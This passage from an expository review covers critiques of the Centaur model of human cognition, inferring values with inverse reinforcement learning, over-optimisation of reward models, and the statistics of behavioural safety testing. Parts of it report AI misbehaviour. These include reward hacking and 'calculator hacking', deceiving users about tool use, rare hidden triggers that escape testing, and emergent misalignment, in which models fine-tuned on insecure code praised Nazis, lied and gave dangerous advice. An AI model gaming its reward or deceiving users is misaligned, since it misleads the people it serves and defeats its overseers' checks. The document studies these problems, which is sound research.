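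That is hard to reconcile with Binz and colleagues' results on the same task, and the conflict is unresolved. Players can earn similar point totals while exploring at different times, but Binz and colleagues also estimated how strongly Centaur favoured the less familiar machine and found a level close to people's.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test was new to Centaur. Players sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback which rule applies and when it changes. Using data from 375 students, Namazova and colleagues found that a psychological model with four adjustable numbers predicted the students better than Centaur and produced more realistic sessions. Centaur far too often kept to a rule after negative feedback or dropped one after positive feedback.

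The comparison favoured the psychological model in one respect, because the researchers had fitted it to data from four fifths of the same students, while Centaur was given no such data. But a psychologist who wants to try out a new experiment on simulated participants has no data to fit either. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using models like Centaur to generate data for experiments that nobody has run yet, and describes such data as often hard to tell from human behaviour.

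A simulator doesn't need to use the same mechanism as people to be useful in this way. Namazova and colleagues compare such a simulator with AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure without modelling how the protein folds. They do require a simulator to reproduce known effects when it runs by itself, and Centaur didn't do so reliably on their three tasks.

### Small changes of wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested models on a different kind of new case. They took 30 one-sentence moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words, or sometimes one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. In one scenario, a man who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to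 4 (extremely ethical), and gave four language models the same task.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48 with the new wording. GPT-4o-mini's moved from −3.90 to −3.82.

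A researcher who tested only the original scenarios would have concluded that any of the four models could replace the participants. On the new wording, Centaur did better than the two GPT models but no better than the Llama model it was built from, so training on ten million human choices hadn't helped here. Schröder and colleagues wrote the new scenarios expecting models to miss the change, so this test is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The general-purpose models tested are also old now, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models less often treat opposites such as "good" and "bad" as similar, a classic mistake of this kind. They advise checking a model against human responses in every new application, which is sensible but removes much of the saving that simulated participants were supposed to bring.

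### Removing parts of the prompt

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to remove information from its input and see whether its predictions get worse. Participants in a gambling experiment look at the gambles. If Centaur predicts their choices equally well without the gambles in its input, it must be using other information.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) used four experiments to separate the task description from the record of past choices. They found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models when it received only the past choices, with no information about the task. When they removed the past choices in other tasks, it did worse than those models. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

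Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and altered the prompt in three ways. One version removed the instructions, another kept only the choices, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur relies on superficial cues and doesn't understand the instructions. However, it predicted best when the prompt was intact, so it was making some use of what they removed.

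Outperforming the psychologists' models is easy in this setting because even a list of past choices alone shows how participants differ, which those models did not take into account. The instruction to answer "J" is also an ambiguous test. The prompt still contained the choices of a real person who had never received that instruction and plainly wasn't following it. To predict that person's next choice well, a model should rely on the past choices and disregard the instruction. A person who did receive the instruction would press J, so Centaur's behaviour is a failure if the aim is to simulate a participant under new instructions, but a success if the aim is to predict the participant in the transcript. Giving the instruction before the first trial, with no past choices in the prompt, would separate these two interpretations.

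Oh and Gobet, in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran the most systematic test of this kind. They divided each prompt into the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw on each trial), the feedback, and the past choices, and removed these in stages in 27 experiments. They tested their eight main fine-tuned models. Their measure was

retention = (ln k − misfit with the altered prompt) / (ln k − misfit with the full prompt)

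where k is the number of possible responses and ln k is the misfit from guessing. With two responses, guessing scores 0.693. If a model scores 0.493 with the full prompt and 0.533 without the instructions, it retains 0.16/0.20, or 80 per cent, of its advantage over guessing. A negative value means that it does worse than guessing.

| What the model receives | Retention |
|---|---|
| The full prompt | 1.00 |
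| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The same layout, with stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

In the last two conditions the model also received a minimal list of permitted responses. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5 per cent of the total loss, masking the content of the stimuli and feedback for 75.7 per cent, and removing the layout for 11.7 per cent.

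Oh and Gobet used these results to test two versions of the shortcut hypothesis. In the first, the past choices give the model everything it needs, so it can ignore the rest of the prompt. In the second, the model uses the regular arrangement of statements on the page to locate the answer, but not what the statements mean. Masking the content removed the models' entire advantage over guessing. Either shortcut would have kept most of that advantage, so neither explains how these models perform in general.

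The 75.7 per cent figure is less reliable as a measure of how much information the content carries. A model that only lacked information could score zero by guessing. These models scored below zero, so the unfamiliar phrases must also have caused confident mistakes. Training a new model on the masked prompts would show how much past choices alone can predict.

The result is also an average across 27 experiments. Retention fell at every stage in 18 of them, but in four of the others, removing more information led to a real improvement in the predictions. Xie and Zhu's finding held up in the two sequential tasks that the studies shared. So a model of this kind may rely on past choices in some experiments and on the stimuli in most others. Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse, which agrees with Liu and Ding's results. This makes sense for experiments the model has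 trained on, because a few trials are enough to identify the task. In a new experiment, the model may have only the instructions to use in predicting the first choice.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the past trials. In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out of three objects. The objects were unrelated from trial to trial, so the order of the trials carried no information, and shuffling it hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another experiment, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling those trials did change the predictions. This suggests that the models use the order of trials when the experiment's design makes it matter, although there was only one experiment of each kind.

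### What a theory would have to add

A model could pass all of these tests and still work quite differently from a person. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as a mechanical clock but wouldn't help anyone understand how the gears work.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news report from the journal *Science*, describes two of their tests. In a memory test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven. In a test of reaction time, the researchers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. The memory result is more informative, because Centaur only produces text and its reaction time is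 presumably just a number it writes down. A person's memory for early digits fades or gets confused with later ones, whereas a language model can look back at all the text in its input. Training on human choices evidently hadn't taught Centaur to imitate the human limit in this test.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of cognition must rule out some patterns of behaviour, as cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar do. These architectures are programs with fixed mechanisms for memory and learning. No serious theory of this kind allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes. Orr and colleagues think that Centaur could fit data with either pattern if trained on it, so they call it a model of behaviour without cognition.

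Orr and colleagues argue that the method used to train Centaur would have fitted some other creature just as readily. Binz and colleagues' finding that Centaur predicts human moves better than artificial ones shows that the finished model has become specific to people, but it doesn't answer that objection. Zhang and colleagues' networks support the objection, since they memorised random labels as perfectly as true ones. But Orr and colleagues overstate Centaur's flexibility when they count 7,000 weights for every human choice in the data, because nearly all of those weights stayed fixed during fine-tuning. The adapters that did change amount to about ten weights per choice, which is still plenty.

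Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants didn't do the same experiments. People saw pictures and worked against the clock, while Centaur read a transcript. In the Go/No-Go task, for example, people must respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others. Orr and colleagues write that nobody has yet given people the written version, which would show whether they behave the same way in it.

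Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to turn the complaint about mechanism into a measurement. They list what a system needs to do the two-step task the way the standard theory supposes people do it. It should update its estimates a little after each reward, combine the probability of reaching each second stage with that stage's value, and hold information in a limited memory. Centaur got credit only for holding information, which is worth one sixth of the total.

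This score depends heavily on how Da Pelo and colleagues read the requirements. They conclude that Centaur doesn't learn from trial to trial because its weights are frozen after training. But Raventós and colleagues' transformers solved new regression problems from examples in their input without any change to their weights, so frozen weights don't rule out learning during a task. Da Pelo and colleagues also conclude from the architecture that Centaur doesn't represent the transition probabilities, but testing this would require looking for them in its internal activity. A low score counts against Centaur as a model of people only if the standard theory of the task is right.

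Da Pelo and colleagues' other evidence is that different language models can reach a similar fit to Centaur's on the two-step task without any training on Psych-101. They gave five models a document describing a possible reward structure and estimated each model's probabilities by asking it for every choice 150 times. Several models had a misfit close to Centaur's. The test covered only 300 human decisions, and Da Pelo and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because Centaur's score came directly from its probabilities, not from repeated answers. Still, the result illustrates that systems with different training histories can fit the same choices about equally well.

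### Brain data

Binz and colleagues' evidence beyond behaviour comes from brain scans, which Centaur's internal activity predicted better than Llama's did. For the two-step task, in which each person made 300 choices, they gave Centaur the same sessions as text and recorded its internal activity before each choice and after each outcome. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression on two blocks of the session to predict the scan from this activity, then tested it on a third block. Centaur did better than Llama at every layer they compared, although neither of the study's cover stories had been in Centaur's training data. The internal quantities of a conventional cognitive model did much worse.

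Da Pelo and colleagues reply that such a correlation can arise because the model and the person receive the same events. Suppose a brain region becomes more active after a reward, and a number inside the network is high whenever the text mentions a reward. The regression will link the two, even if the person uses the reward to revise a plan and the network uses it only to predict a repeated press. A conventional cognitive model has only a few internal numbers for the regression to use, so it was likely to come last. Da Pelo and colleagues also report that a procedure that doesn't use a language model's internal activity produces high correlations with the same brain data.

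Shared events can't easily explain why Centaur did better than Llama, because both received the same text. Fine-tuning must have changed how the network represents the task in a way that helps a linear regression predict the brain scans. The network may now choose in a more human way, or it may only represent more clearly the rewards and choices that the brain also registers. Orr and colleagues call the claim about brain data "serious overreach" because nobody has proposed which part of Centaur corresponds to which part of the brain.

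In the scans of people reading sentences, the small gain in correlation had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.0002 to 0.013, and no single layer showed a significant gain. Binz and colleagues included this test mainly to check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the match in an unrelated setting, and the result is good enough evidence that it hadn't.

### The defence of prediction

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they hadn't responded by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who wasn't involved in either study, is quoted in the article. He thinks that four tasks can't refute the whole programme, but that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof onto its supporters.

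The paper in which Binz and colleagues introduced Psych-201 is the closest thing to a reply. Jian-Qiao Zhu, one of the two critics who proposed the shortcut, is among its many co-authors. The paper found that fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions on new tasks, which counts against the view that Centaur only memorised its training experiments. But the improvement is in predicting a person's next response from their real history. The paper doesn't repeat the simulations on which Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did poorly, and it doesn't address mechanism.

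Binz and colleagues originally claimed less about theory than some critics suggest. They described turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, and gave an example of how a model that explains nothing could help people find an explanation.

Binz and colleagues used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated it positively. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of the participants' strategy. According to this description, participants pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers wrote this strategy as a formula and scored it by the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the total misfit plus two for each adjustable number, so lower is better. The formula scored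 better than the three strategies from the original study, but its score of 181.7 was worse than Centaur's 72.5. Some of the behaviour was therefore predictable in a way that the formula did not capture.

Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula hadn't. Suppose the most reliable expert likes only product A, and the next two like only product B. The formula predicts B, by two ratings to one. In cases like this, people had often chosen A. When they replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

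Unlike Centaur, the new formula gives a possible account of how people choose, in which they weigh the number of positive ratings against the reliability of the experts who gave them. Centaur's predictions showed that something was left to explain and where to look for it, and they could do this whether or not Centaur chooses as people do. As with any model that fits, another formula might match these choices equally well.

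## Learning what people value from what they choose

Suppose a model correctly predicted every choice a person would make in every possible situation, so that generalisation was no longer a concern. Anyone who wanted to use the model to help that person would still need to know which choices were mistakes, and they couldn't work that out from the choices alone.

### Inferring goals from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses it to look for the behaviour that gets the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. There are usually many, a problem they called degeneracy. For example,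 a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then as good as every other.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which action is best. Other ambiguity disappears when the person acts in new surroundings. A commuter who always takes the motorway may want to arrive early or may just enjoy driving fast, and what they do when there is a traffic jam will show which.

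Errors can also help show what people value, if they follow a known pattern. Suppose a person takes cake over salad with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(c − s))), where c and s are the values they place on cake and salad. If they take cake 73 per cent of the time, c − s is about 1. Someone who never errs and always takes cake reveals only that c is larger than s. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, uses an assumption of this kind to deal with ambiguity that remains even when optimal behaviour is known perfectly.

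### Three explanations of a preference for cake

All these methods assume the researcher knows how people turn what they want into what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including a person's biases and errors. The researcher has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

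Take a person who always chooses cake over salad.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| Wants salad and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Salad |
| Acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards | Either |

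All three explanations predict cake every time, so observing another thousand lunches won't distinguish them. Observing other kinds of situation won't either, because each explanation can be extended to fit any behaviour. The first can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The second can give −1 instead of 1, and in the third the planner can list what the person does. Asking the person doesn't help either, because the answer is more behaviour to explain. Someone who says "I'd rather have salad" may be admitting to a weakness or trying to sound healthy.

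Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always behaves that way.

A preference for simple explanations often makes learning possible despite results like this, but it doesn't help here because the pairs in the table are among the simplest that reproduce the behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Any correct pair of planner and reward function also reproduces the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than that. Each pair in the table is only slightly longer, since it needs just the program and a brief addition, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever this program does".

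The realistic pair, with sensible wants and ordinary human failings, is probably longer because it must also specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A realistic planner would have to account for the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann make this argument informally and call the claim a conjecture.

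Their result about opposites is firmer. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function gives a pair that predicts the same behaviour and is about as short in any programming language that can express the reversal briefly. So even if the realistic pair were the simplest, we could not use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

Looking at a person's reasoning might reveal what they value when their choice alone does not. In another of their examples, Alice has a full house at poker, and only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her. She calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. Someone who could follow the steps of her reasoning could tell which explanation was right, but only if they knew what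 each step stood for.

### Assumptions about how people choose

People who see a friend eat cake every day don't conclude that the friend longs for salad, because they share assumptions about what others want and how well they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They write that their result is "no reason for despair" and think a few such assumptions, together with plenty of data, might be enough to infer what people value. But they deny that the assumptions can come from observing behaviour. Armstrong explains in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that, for the same reason, a network can't learn people's biases and values together from behaviour alone.

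The obvious assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. A comment on the forum post *reward learning summary* suggests making this precise by favouring planners that would get a high average reward if the reward function were random. If the rewards for cake and salad are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average reward is 2/3 for a planner that takes the better option, 1/2 for one that always takes cake, and 1/3 for one that takes the worse option. This counts against the habit and the perverse salad lover. But a planner that never errs scores highest, so a strong version of this assumption would treat every choice as what the person wants.

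*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a similar trade-off in models of choice. A model that assumes people are perfectly rational makes predictions for any situation, but people aren't perfectly rational. A list of known biases is more accurate in the situations psychologists have studied, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new situation. Ho and Griffiths see promise in resource rationality, the theory that people choose as well as they can given that thinking takes time and effort. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this theory might explain many apparent biases as sensible ways to save time and effort, but they expect applying it to be extremely difficult in practice.

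Data on known biases can help with particular cases. Suppose someone orders salad when booking a week ahead but takes cake at the table. If people divide the value of anything by one plus the number of days until it happens, a single set of wants can explain both choices. Say the cake gives 10 units of pleasure when eaten and 15 units of discomfort the next day. At the table, the cake is worth 10 − 15/2, or 2.5, so the person takes it. A week earlier, it is worth 10/8 − 15/9, or about −0.4, so the person orders salad.

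A researcher could estimate this rule from behaviour, but would still have to decide which choice to respect. Treating the booking as the person's real wish and the cake as a lapse is a normative assumption.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that a model of how people choose can be improved by adding details such as this bias by hand or by learning the model from data. Neither is likely to make the model exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore works out how far people's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the model leads to wrong conclusions about their values.

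### Living with several possible answers

Researchers can work out which reward functions the data allow and check whether the differences between them matter, rather than adding assumptions until only one is left. This approach is called partial identification. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies it to several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. The paper treats the ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

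Ambiguity about what people value is often harmless when they and the system that learns from them face the same environment, but a small change in the environment can make it matter. Suppose a restaurant's dessert of the day is cake half the time and pie half the time, and customers order before they know which it is. Their orders can reveal that the dessert is worth 5 to them on average, but not whether cake and pie are worth 5 each, 10 and 0, or −20 and 30. At a restaurant that always serves cake, whether they should order dessert depends on which of these is true. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward can take any value wherever the chances of the outcomes have changed.

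Asking customers to choose directly between cake and pie would settle the matter. If people compared every possible pair of episodes, including very short ones, an unlimited number of times, and their errors followed the formula used above for cake and salad, their choices would determine every reward except those for impossible events. Comparisons without errors would reveal less, because they show the order of people's preferences but not their strength.

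### Reward models

Developers of AI assistants use comparisons of this kind. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score r. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then

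P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one a person will choose. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of people's choices. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. Adding 10 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

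The formula's built-in planner assumes that people choose what they value, with random errors. The formula therefore treats any consistent bias among raters, such as a liking for flattery, as something they value.

Developers then optimise an assistant against the reward model. The simplest method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's weights to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates.

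### Reward models that agree until someone optimises against them

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ when they fit the same comparisons equally well. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The table shows their average accuracy on held-out comparisons, with the standard deviation across the 25.

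| Weights | Summaries of online posts | Helpfulness in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |

Despite these similar scores, at every model size, two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners out of 16 answers more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94 per cent of the time, so the reward models still agreed far more than chance. But each one rated its own winners much more highly than the others did, and the gap did not disappear in larger models. Reinforcement learning against one reward model made the 25 reward models disagree more. This is another example of underspecification, and here the optimisation itself produces the unfamiliar cases.

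Combining five reward models reduced the problem, especially when they came from different pretraining seeds, but it didn't help with errors that all five shared. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic layouts, and summaries became too long when the model was trained for quality and too short when it was trained for factual accuracy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved more generally that as the group of reward models grows, their independent errors average out, and the assistant converges on whatever their average score favours, including any shared mistake.

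### Over-optimisation

To find out how far optimisation can go before it does harm, researchers need to know how good the answers really are. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict its choices. Because the gold model's scores are correct by definition, the experiment measures errors in predicting judgements, not errors in the judgements themselves.

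As they optimised harder, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assistant's original behaviour. That divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the formula gives the following.

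| Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. In the formula for reinforcement learning, β ln d replaces βd. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

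Random error can't easily explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of score would mean an extra half a point of gold score on average. The gain would be smaller than it looked but would never turn into a loss. Something must go wrong specifically among the answers with very high scores.

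Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, whereas four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out error are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. This gives some support for using held-out error as a guide, although Eisenstein and colleagues' results show that it doesn't determine which answers a reward model ranks highest.

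### Larger reward models and more comparisons since 2025

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. According to their theory, the gain over the original assistant can be at most about

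σ√(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted divergence from the original behaviour, σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m answers is only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. When comparisons are the bottleneck and p is 1, it would take about a trillion comparisons to double the gain from 1,000. The formula also implies that developers should let an assistant move further from its original behaviour only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

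The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models do generalise to similar answers, but the predicted curve still fitted them well. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, it explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. A curve proportional to ln M explained 99.0 per cent, but a straight line in M explained only 57.1 per cent. The slow growth is therefore well supported in this setting, though its exact form is less certain. The test did not include human raters or reinforcement learning.

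How much scale helps also depends on what the reward model has to judge. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as the preferences. With more data, models of every size got better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. Only the largest model improved consistently on questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems. More data didn't help models of any size on tests of subjective preference.

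Length may be part of the reason. Early in training, the models predicted readers' votes with 82 per cent accuracy when the longer answer had won, but with only 57 per cent accuracy when the shorter one had. The second figure rose slowly with more data, so the models were gradually relying less on length, a shortcut that their training data contradicted. Some of the subjective tests reward length, so this improvement looks like a loss on them. But even after Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, more data did not improve results on these tests.

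Careful selection of data can matter more than model size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of which people and language models curated together. A reward model with 1.7 billion weights trained with this collection beat the best earlier 70-billion-weight model on average across seven benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test how well a reward model judges a fixed set of answers, which is easier than judging answers found by searching for its errors.

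The language model that a reward model starts from also influences its preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons and had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models scored words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, while the Gemma models did so for words about love and relationships. Training on about 100,000 comparisons largely removed this difference, but not the difference between these models and ones built on a third family, Qwen. Among the original language models, the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour text written by the language model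 they started from.

Scale also does not eliminate over-optimisation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better, in systems that handle both images and text. Larger models and better-designed rewards each reduced it, but the best combination of the two, with 32 billion weights, still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

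Developers can also collect new comparisons after each round of optimisation, so that the data include the kinds of answer the assistant has learned to give. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold model. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

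## What behavioural tests show about an AI model, and what other evidence adds

A reward model's score can keep rising while the assistant's answers get worse, so developers also test the assistant itself. If it passes every test, they can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often it fails, provided the tests resemble how people will use it.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose an assistant fails in a fraction p of cases. It passes all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 per cent when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

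| Tests without a failure | Limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99.97% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5% |

If a trigger occurs in one conversation in a million, a set of 100,000 test conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If the assistant then has ten million conversations a day, the trigger will occur about ten times a day.

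The limit holds only if the tests are independent and the grader notices every failure. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and 100 small variations of each, and the variations of a scenario always pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, and the limit is 3 per cent. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test cases come from the same source as the cases in real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real conversations are of a kind that the tests never include. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate on the other 99 per cent is probably below 0.003 per cent. The overall failure rate could still be just over 1 per cent, because the assistant might fail in every conversation of the missing kind.

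Testers can also search deliberately for failures. Suppose a failure's trigger appears in one in a million prompts in ordinary use. If testers can guess enough about the trigger to write prompts that contain it one time in a thousand, 3,000 tests have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. However, the failure rate in such a test doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

### Tests drawn from real use

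One way to meet the sampling condition is to take the test cases from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with one model, cut each off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

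Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The method was most useful for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Where a comparison was possible, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly in 12 of 13 cases, versus 7 using a set of deliberately difficult prompts. When rates changed little, assuming that the new model would behave like the old one worked about as well.

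The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a trick called calculator hacking. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is good evidence that behavioural tests can forecast ordinary behaviour in use. But the forecasts concern conversations much like those people had already had, and the study left out business customers and OpenAI's coding agent. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003 per cent, far too high for a one-in-a-million trigger. Forecasting is also harder for outsiders because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see private conversations. Forecasts from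 a public collection of chats were weaker but still informative.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 how far a model's behaviour can change outside the situations in its training data. They fine-tuned language models on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not warn about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of these behaviours. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

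The experiment had two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests when the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Betley and colleagues suggested that such a request explains the bad code without any malice by the assistant. The two insecure-code datasets therefore had identical answers but produced different behaviour elsewhere, and a score for how well each model reproduces those answers would not have predicted the difference.

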